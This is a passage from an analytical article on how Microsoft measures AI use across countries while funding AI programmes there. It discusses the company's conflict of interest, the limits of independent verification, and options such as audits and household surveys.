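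Spending figures by country would help even without a formal experiment. They would let people outside Microsoft compare the growth of AI use in the countries that received the most money per person with its growth in similar countries that received little, which they cannot do at present. If use grew no faster where Microsoft spent more, that would be a sign that the spending may not be working. If it grew faster, researchers would still have to rule out the explanation that Microsoft tends to invest where business is good.

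### The investor keeps the count

Microsoft pays for the programme, sells AI services in the same countries and calculates the measure of AI use. It can benefit whether the gap in AI use widens or narrows. A widening gap supports its call for investment and for governments to create demand, and a narrowing one would let it say the programme was working.

Microsoft's explanations can also favour what it sells. The January report attributes the lead of countries such as Singapore and Norway to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government adoption. It does not test this against other explanations, such as income, which Misra and colleagues found to be closely related to AI use. The report does include a case that fits this explanation poorly, the United States, which leads in infrastructure but came only 24th in use.

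There is no sign that Microsoft has manipulated the numbers. It published its method, including weaknesses that few readers would have found, and anyone can download the country figures. The figures also count users of competitors' chatbots. Few other companies with comparable data have released anything so detailed about AI use in poor countries. Without Microsoft's data, much of the debate about the AI divide would have to rely on website traffic and guesswork.

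Outsiders can divide, rank and average the published percentages, but they cannot reproduce them from scratch because only Microsoft has the telemetry, the counts of Windows devices and the proportion of people in each country who share their data. They also can't be sure that the method has stayed the same. According to the January and May reports, Microsoft adjusts its figures for internet penetration. The technical paper's main formula doesn't include this adjustment, and the paper uses internet penetration only to calculate AI use among people who are online. The reports may just describe the method loosely, but if Microsoft has changed it, part of the difference in the figures between periods could come from that change.

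An outside auditor with access to the telemetry could settle that question without exposing anyone's browsing. Governments could also collect their own data without waiting for an audit. Kenya's statistics office, for example, could add a question about AI use to a household survey and ask it in a few hundred villages before the Starlink hubs open and again a year later. Unlike Microsoft's telemetry, the survey would include people who don't own a computer.
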